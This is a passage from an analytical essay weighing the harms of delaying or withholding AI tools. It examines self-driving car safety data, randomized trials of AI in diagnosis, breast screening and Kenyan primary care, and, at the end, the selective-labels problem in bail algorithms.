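Some of the systems described here had already passed an institutional check. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that colleagues worried PxDx was in a "legal gray zone", but that the legal department approved it. Australian government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal sent to cabinet the next year said none was needed. Companies testing self-driving cars in the US could choose whether to send regulators a safety self-assessment. The NTSB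 recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona have experts examine each company's plans before issuing a permit, which the state had not done before the Tempe crash.

Green could reply that Cigna and the Australian government made these decisions in private, whereas his process requires publication and evidence from tests. If the Australian government had been required to explain income averaging publicly, welfare lawyers would probably have seen the problem before it sent the first debt notice. But publicity alone might not have stopped the scheme. Newspapers were reporting many complaints about false debts by early 2017, and the government kept using averaging until November 2019. A public approval process would also need someone with the power to withdraw approval, and the complaints and successful appeals would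 have given that person good reason to do so.

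## The case that withholding AI does harm

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. Others reply that decisions made without algorithms also do harm, and that anyone who withholds a better tool should have to justify that too.

Critics of withholding AI argue that unaided people make errors that hurt others, and that an AI tool would prevent some of these errors while causing less harm than it prevents. The avoidable harm continues as long as a regulator or profession delays or restricts the tool. On this view, restricting the tool needs justification as much as using it does.

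Few people dispute that decisions made without AI do harm. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in the reply that Wachter published, cite research that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They also cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking drugs considered inappropriate for their age. Most of the disagreement is about how many errors a particular tool would prevent, which these figures don't show.

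### Lobel's case for comparison

The legal scholar Orly Lobel makes the argument most fully in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023). She thinks critics apply a double standard in policy debates by demanding perfection from machines instead of comparing them with the people who do the job now. She also thinks these debates give more weight to the risks of using a tool than to the risks of not using it. Reporters question the accuracy of software that reads scans, for example, but rarely ask why a regulator hasn't approved it as the safest option. She makes the same criticism of the EU's draft AI Act, which covered the risks of using AI but not those of failing to use a better system.

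Lobel wants lawmakers to weigh both kinds of risk. Where a machine has a clear advantage, she wants them to consider a right to an automated decision alongside the right to a human one. Someone who feared that a loan officer was prejudiced could then ask for an automated decision.

Lobel accepts that inaccuracy, manipulation and job losses are real risks, and she doesn't try to evaluate the many systems she describes. Her article therefore supports a way of judging tools but doesn't show that any particular tool passes. There is also good reason to be stricter with machines, because their errors repeat wherever people use them. Lobel stresses that developers can correct their systems, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

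### What a delay costs

Suppose the doctors in a health system miss 500 dangerous illnesses a year, and an AI tool would catch 100 of these but cause 30 equally harmful errors. Once the health system knows this, each year it delays using the tool leads to a net 70 avoidable errors.

Waiting can be worthwhile before anyone knows how well the tool works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it prevents 70 harmful errors a year and a 30% chance that it adds 150 in ordinary use. A health system that adopts it immediately can expect to prevent 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 150 = 4 errors a year, or 20 over five years. If the health system first runs a one-year trial that shows whether the tool works, and adopts it only if it does, it can expect to prevent 0.7 × 70 = 49 errors in each of the remaining four years, or 196 in total.

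Holding the trial first does so much better because the calculation assumes nobody would notice the harm in ordinary use. If good monitoring revealed the harm within a year and the health system then withdrew the tool, immediate adoption would prevent 200 errors, slightly more than holding the trial first. So the case against delay is strong if a tool has already passed a good test, or if someone can quickly detect any harm and stop it.

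### Whether doctors have a duty to use better tools

A doctor who ignores a tool known to prevent harm may be failing their patients. Courts usually judge doctors by what other careful doctors do, which protects a profession that is slow to change. But in *T.J. Hooper*, a well-known 1932 case from outside medicine, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard. A court could reason the same way about a hospital that declined to use a cheap, proven tool.

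The duty to use an AI tool seems to fit hospitals better than individual doctors, since a hospital can test the tool on its own patients. The duty also depends on the doctor's skill. A tool that matches the median doctor would improve decisions by the weaker half of doctors, but could make the best doctors' decisions worse if they deferred to it. The weaker doctors, who have the strongest duty to use the tool, may also be the least likely to realise they need it.

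Requiring doctors to consult a tool might achieve little if they could then ignore its advice. On the view in the JAMA article, doctors would sometimes have to leave the decision entirely to the AI.

### Self-driving cars

The best-known estimate of the harm done by waiting comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their work, which compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they are slightly safer than human drivers with one of waiting until they are nearly perfect.

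In Kalra and Groves's early-release scenario, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven by 2060, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other scenario, nearly perfect self-driving cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and in all of them early release saved more lives in the long run.

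The initial 10% safety improvement accounts for little of this benefit. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of the miles that year, they would have prevented only about 185 of those deaths. Most of the benefit comes later, when the cars are much safer and most people use them. The model also assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more. If developers could improve them just as quickly with simulations and small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer deaths than the model estimates.

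Kalra adds that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thinks the right policy is probably somewhere between the two. (Her husband co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, Nuro, but RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

No car like the one in the first scenario went on sale in 2020. Waymo has instead introduced driverless taxis city by city, and several studies have compared them with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo publishes its own comparison with police records. A third study used insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises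 its results.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result per mile |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features |

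The IIHS result is based on a small number of crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which means about 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 203 expected for human drivers over the same distance. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than for human drivers in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two sources cover different periods and count different kinds of crash, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

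In comparing its cars with human drivers, Waymo excludes freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

There is much less evidence about deaths, the outcome the RAND model counts. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that people in cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo would, but three expected deaths are too few to support so precise a claim.

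The results also apply only to Waymo, so they would not have been a reason to trust the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares the types of crash their cars have, so it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash less often than people do.

Even with these limits, a city like those where Waymo already operates would now need a good reason to keep the company's cars out. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, makes the same complaint as Lobel, that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

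### When the alternative is no help

Lobel also objects to comparing AI only with the best experts. Most patients wouldn't otherwise have two trained radiologists read their scan, so software that does slightly worse than two radiologists may be less disappointing than it sounds. Even people who have a doctor may wait a long time. McCormick (2026) writes in *As a family doc, I’m not ready to surrender* that his next in-person appointment is three to four months away. For someone who can't see a doctor, or who has no lawyer for an eviction hearing, AI should be compared with what they would do on their own.

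Suppose 1,000 people have a medical problem. Of these, 700 can see a doctor, who gives the right advice 90% of the time. The other 300 have to decide for themselves and are right 50% of the time. An AI would be right 80% of the time.

| Who gets advice from the AI | People who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 780 |
| Only the 300 without a doctor | 870 |
| Everyone, instead of a doctor | 800 |

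Giving the AI to people without a doctor helps far more than replacing doctors with it. If a doctor had to approve every answer, the 300 people without a doctor couldn't use the AI, and the total would stay at 780 unless the AI changed the doctors' own advice.

Comparing the AI with "no help" can still overstate the AI's benefit. Some of the 300 would go to an emergency room if they were worried enough, and false reassurance from the AI could keep them at home. A fair test would compare the AI with what these people actually do without it.

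### "Economy class"

Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he describes a basic service that would be safe, generally effective and convenient, but "not that personal". It would manage many chronic diseases, while people who could afford to see a human would pay to do so. He imagines patients choosing between a human psychiatrist at $300 an hour and an AI one at $20 a month.

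The JAMA article quotes his phrase and disagrees. If the article is right that AI alone will be better, patients who pay extra for a doctor's judgement could get worse diagnoses than patients diagnosed by AI alone.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wachter told Tradeoffs that the expensive tier might offer "maybe no greater clinical outcomes", and Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that he and Emanuel have joined Alon Bergman in proposing a licensing system for clinical AI, like the one for doctors. They still disagree about how much the personal part of care is worth. If patients are more likely to take their medicine when a doctor they trust has persuaded them, that part of care affects their health as well as their comfort. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to AI-only care or to a doctor with AI and tracking their health.

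Wachter points out that US health care already has two tiers. People with good insurance can see a doctor, and many others end up in the emergency room. Adequate AI care could improve care in the lower tier, even if a two-tier service sounds unfair. It would be harder to defend if it also gave insurers a reason to move people out of the upper tier.

### From trials to ordinary use

A tool that does well in a study may do little good in a clinic. Wachter's own example is electronic health records. He says doctors would never go back to paper, but most have found that the records do surprisingly little to make care better, safer or cheaper. He partly blames hospitals for installing the technology without changing how people worked.

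Patients may also use AI less skilfully than researchers do. Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms. They say a participant might report the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", whereas a real patient would not.

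This is a fair criticism, though real patients can play down their symptoms too. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of AMIE, a Google system that questions patients itself. Expert physicians favourably rated 97% of AMIE's attempts to draw out the main complaint, compared with 50% of doctors' attempts. But the patients were actors, who had presumably learned what was wrong with them. Better advice also may not improve health. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that the Kenyan trial found better-rated care but no proven gain for patients.

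### Who bears the harm, and who agreed to it

The tool in the earlier example prevents 100 errors and causes 30. Some of those 30 patients would have been fine without it, and the benefit to other patients is little comfort to them.

Careful drivers could lose out in a similar way. A driver who is 30% safer than average would raise her risk by more than a quarter if she switched to a car that was only 10% safer than average. Waymo's cars seem to benefit people outside the car too, since the company reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

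In medicine, the buyer of an AI tool may not want what the patient wants. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, argues that patients, clinicians and insurers have never fully shared the same goals. He told Tradeoffs that software could steer doctors towards a $2,000 drug that works as well as a $20,000 one, or towards the expensive drug if that earned the hospital more. A better diagnosis also does little for someone who can't pay for treatment. In The Nation (2026), doctors who treat poor patients argue that enthusiasm for AI misses the main problem, as their patients lose jobs, homes and public health insurance.

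Consent can answer some of these worries. A patient can agree to AI care if they know its error rate and can realistically choose a doctor instead, though they are less free to choose if the doctor costs $5,000 a year more. Pedestrians can't consent to the risk from cars, whether a person or a computer is driving. When individuals can't choose, the public has to decide, and people who bear extra risk have a claim to protection or compensation.

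### When the cheap substitute replaces the original

McCormick complains that health leaders plan to replace primary care doctors even though patients need more of them. If so, comparing AI with "no help" could become self-fulfilling, because if a clinic closes after AI arrives, its patients have nothing else.

How much this matters depends on how good the AI is. In the earlier example, even replacing every doctor with AI would raise the number of people who get the right answer from 780 to 800. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, it would still add 30 right answers among the 300 people without a doctor. But each person who lost their doctor because of it would be 30 percentage points less likely to get the right answer, so the gain would disappear once 100 people had lost their doctors.

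Wachter predicts that AI won't replace any doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years, and says his hospital can't hire radiologists fast enough. He also says that health systems can no longer afford to solve problems by hiring, so AI could still keep the care provided by people from expanding.

### How much proof is enough

Supporters of medical AI disagree about what should happen before it is released. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law by the Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The law would let a company's AI diagnose and prescribe without human supervision of each case, first under a provisional two-year licence. If the state didn't decide on the application within 90 days, the company would automatically get that licence on its own sworn statement. To keep practising, the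 AI would have to do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

Vinod Khosla's investment firm, Khosla Ventures, proposes that regulators approve the AI only after it beats the median physician's quality and error rate in each area of medicine.

The argument from avoidable harm supports the Khosla test more than the Cicero bill, because it depends on the withheld tool being better, and an overworked state office that misses a deadline has not established whether it is. The bill could still work if someone independent measured patients' health during the provisional period and could withdraw the licence quickly. Neither standard fits every patient. A median doctor is too low a bar for someone who would otherwise see an excellent specialist, and may be too high for someone who would otherwise see nobody. Regulators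 would need results from ordinary use for each of these groups, and new results after major changes to the software.

Such results are hard to collect even for cars, though crashes are much easier to count than missed diagnoses. The IIHS researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions, and their paper, *Rise of the machines*, warns that this method can't keep up as fleets grow. Unless the federal data improve, regulators could be slow to notice if a software update made the cars less safe.

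## Do clinicians make fewer errors with AI?

Trials of AI in medicine measure errors in different ways. Some score doctors' answers to written cases, others count the cancers that screening finds, and a few track whether patients recover. The benefit is clearest in screening, and is harder to find the more directly a trial measures patients' health.

### Written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so a model could not have memorised the answers. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that chance could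 easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The gap between 76% and 92% fits the JAMA article's claim that doctors can make a good AI's results worse. But 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model once or never, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later gave doctors the same six cases with purpose-built software. The software used GPT-4, which was instructed to analyse each case itself, compare its answer with the doctor's, and criticise both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other 43 answered first and scored 75%. After seeing the AI's analysis and being allowed to revise their answers, they scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. This was not statistically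 different from the scores of the doctors who used it, but the trial graded only 30 AI answers and could have missed a modest advantage for the AI.

Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from the chance to think again, and no group revised its answers without AI to test this. The comparison between 85% and 75% avoids this problem because it is between two randomly assigned groups answering for the first time. This comparison is the best evidence from written cases that AI can help doctors.

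Everett and colleagues credit how their software structured the work, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. This is plausible, but their doctors also had more practice with AI, and only six of the 70 had never used it.

Both trials used a 19-point score that gives 12 points for listing facts for and against three possible diagnoses and only two for the final diagnosis. A doctor who names the right disease but leaves some boxes blank loses points, whereas a language model usually fills every box. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis.

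On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's analysis raised the second group's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Nearly one change in five was therefore for the worse, even though the AI was usually right. (Experiments that deliberately feed doctors wrong advice find larger losses.)

The order of work also affected the AI. When doctors gave it their answers first, its list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first, even though it had been instructed to ignore the doctor's answers. An AI that is influenced by a doctor's answers is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

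### Real records and photographs

The person who writes up a case has already decided which facts matter. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on messier material, the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors listed likely diagnoses using what the record contained at three points in each visit. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from an AI.

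| Point in the visit | o1: exact or very close diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two. The AI seems most useful early on, when doctors have little information, but the department's main job then is to decide who needs urgent care. Brodeur and colleagues call the task a proof of concept for this reason. They also gave the doctors only text, which probably handicapped them more than the AI, because doctors normally see and examine the patient.

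Neither doctor had AI help, and nobody used the answers to treat patients. The study shows that o1 could have offered useful advice, but it doesn't show that doctors would have made fewer errors with it.

A Microsoft system announced in October 2026 diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors.

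Experienced specialists can still be more accurate than some AI systems. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 652 doctors with three AI systems on images of skin lesions from everyday practice. Doctors with more than ten years' experience named the right type of lesion 74.2% of the time, and those with less than three years' experience did so 68.2% of the time. The best AI was right 72.2% of the time, about the same as doctors with three to ten years' experience. If every doctor adopted the best AI's answer, the newest doctors would become more accurate and the most experienced slightly less accurate. Doctors who used the AI selectively might do better than doctors or the AI alone, but the study didn't test this.

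The AI was better than the doctors at separating harmless lesions from cancers. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the AI had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 0.82. Together these imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so the AI would have missed roughly three in ten cancers. The doctors accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Since a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, that trade-off could well be better for patients despite the doctors' lower score.

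### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The trial therefore compared AI and, for most women, one radiologist with two radiologists and no AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44%. Even so, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Subtracting the cancers from the number of women recalled for more tests leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without, so the extra cancers came at a cost of only seven extra false alarms. (The Google system described earlier raised about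 five for each extra cancer.)

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years after a woman's last screening. A fall in these would be better evidence that screening had caught dangerous cancers in time.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
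|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this amounts to 11 women out of about 106,000. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading wasn't much worse, which they defined as a rise of no more than 20%, and the result met that standard. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release reproduced by ecancer, overstates the result by claiming that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%.

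The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help those women. Others may be *overdiagnosed*, meaning that they would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers at screening and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers.

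Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never do so. About half of these were high-grade, the more worrying kind. The other 53 were invasive, and most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening rounds should help show whether the AI found cancers early, because if it did, the women in its group should have fewer left to find.

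The trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The position paper also cites studies elsewhere that found 17% to 18% more cancers with AI, but those studies were not randomized.

Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In one trial, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, they found one in 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The increase in the first trial came mainly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

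Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The first claim is consistent with these trials. The second relies on Goh and colleagues' study as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, and Everett and colleagues' results are evidence against that claim.

### Two studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training rather than a full medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer types. A green signal means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can choose to read. A red one shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

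In the first study, Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on this study, which covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors looked for errors in patients' records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about 35% of visits without AI and 29% of visits with it contained a diagnostic error.

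This is a large effect in ordinary clinics, but the doctors judged errors from the records, and AI Consult also prompts officers to complete those records. An officer who asked about a patient's cough but didn't write down the answer could appear to have made an error, and a reminder to record it would remove the apparent error without changing the patient's care. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where missing notes seem especially likely to be mistaken for poor care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

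The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

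By those rates, treatment failed slightly more often with AI. But the trial's main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The ratio was 1.08 in the raw figures and fell to 0.77 when Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for each patient's clinic and officer.

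### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

Suppose a trial has two clinics, and AI cuts failures by a quarter in both. Clinic A has sicker patients and, by chance, most of the officers who use AI.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 81 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 4,000 (1.7%) |

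AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic where failure is more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. One clinic, Zimmerman, provided 1,088 patients for the AI group and 401 for the control group, while another, Pipeline, provided 90 and 585. This could happen because Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, and the 103 officers, spread over 16 clinics, might not be split evenly within each clinic. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison made the AI look worse than it was. Officers can also differ in skill or in the patients they see, so the adjustment for officers may have contributed too.

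The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide. Estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Even the adjusted result doesn't show that AI helped, because its confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The best estimate is that AI prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, but it might prevent 13 or cause one. The trial had only 196 failures to analyse and was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take well over 30,000 patients.

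### Why better records may not change what happens to patients

An expert panel rated 2,000 records from the trial. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Like the measures that Ranji criticised, these ratings describe the process of care rather than the patient's health.

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If AI prevents 55 diagnostic errors in 1,000 visits, as the first Kenyan study suggests, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, then AI would prevent about three failures, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. This trial was far too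 small to detect that difference. Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer, and the researchers estimate that measuring a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients.

Two weeks is also too short for some errors to do visible harm. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She says he would have gone home without the alert. If his cold had cleared up and nobody had found the defect, a 14-day follow-up could have recorded his treatment as a success.

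Better notes may also not lead to different treatment. The trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they managed high blood pressure or malnutrition. (These comparisons covered fewer patients, so they could have missed small improvements.)

Officers often didn't take the advice either. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases.

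Some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool, because Penda had used an earlier version since February 2024. In the first study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, which suggests that they had begun to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If those habits lasted, the trial would underestimate how much the tool could help clinicians who had never used it.

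AI Consult could be worth having even if its effect on health is small. It cost about four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and running the system around the model, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group.

### What carries over to newer models

Trials have found that clinicians with AI detect more breast cancers and adenomas and can do better on written cases. They have also found that primary care records contain fewer errors when AI checks them. None of these trials has shown that patients recover more often or live longer. Most used AI that newer systems have replaced, which matters more for some results than others.

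Results for AI working alone go out of date quickly. On five written cases about how to manage a patient's care, Brodeur and colleagues report a median score of 42% for GPT-4 and 89% for o1-preview, an early version of o1. Doctors scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4. GPT-4 was only slightly better than doctors at this task, but o1-preview, released less than two years later, was far ahead. The six diagnostic cases that Goh and colleagues used are now too easy to show how much newer models have improved. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on them, and o1-preview's 97% was not significantly higher.

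A newer system isn't always better at what matters, though. In the skin study, an AI that used other information as well as images scored 66.3%, six points lower than a related model that used images alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian mammograms to compare the software from the Swedish trial with a later version. The later version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. So upgrading the software might not help radiologists find more of the cancers they now miss.

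An update or a new setting can also change what a score means. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British screening services ran Google's system on live scans, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a scan needed recalibration. A hospital can't assume it will get the Swedish results with different software, or even with a new version of the same software.

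It's harder to say how a better model would change results for clinicians *with* AI. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. A perfect model would have scored only eight points higher than GPT-4, so the doctors could have gained twice that by making full use of GPT-4. In Kenya too, officers seem to have lost more by not acting on good alerts than by acting on bad ones. A better model would probably detect errors that GPT-4o missed, and clinicians might trust it more. But a hospital may gain more at first by helping clinicians act on good advice. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use it.

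Clinicians also change. They may get better at using AI with practice, or they may lose some of their own skill, as one colonoscopy study suggests. The trials so far mostly compare AI-assisted clinicians with clinicians who trained and worked without AI, and that comparison will become harder as fewer such clinicians remain.

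## Do judges, caseworkers and recruiters decide better with algorithms?

Researchers can usually check a diagnosis by following the patient, but when a judge at a bail hearing keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, lenders and employers rarely learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid or a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

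### Outcomes that nobody sees

At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home until the trial. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails the other 30. Seven of those released miss court. An algorithm would also jail 30 people, but only 15 of them are the same people. The judge released the other 15, and five of them missed court, so the algorithm would have prevented five of the seven missed appearances. However, it would also have released 15 people whom the judge jailed. If all of them had come to court, only two defendants would have missed court in total. If none had, 17 would have. Court records therefore don't show whether the algorithm would have done much better or much worse than the judge.

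This is the *selective labels* problem. The judge may have jailed some of the 15 defendants for a good reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records makes the algorithm look better than it is.

The problem affects judges as well as researchers. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that people can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have committed no crime if released. This may push judges to be too harsh.

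### Using lenient judges to test strict ones

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses much of the problem that researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges release to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

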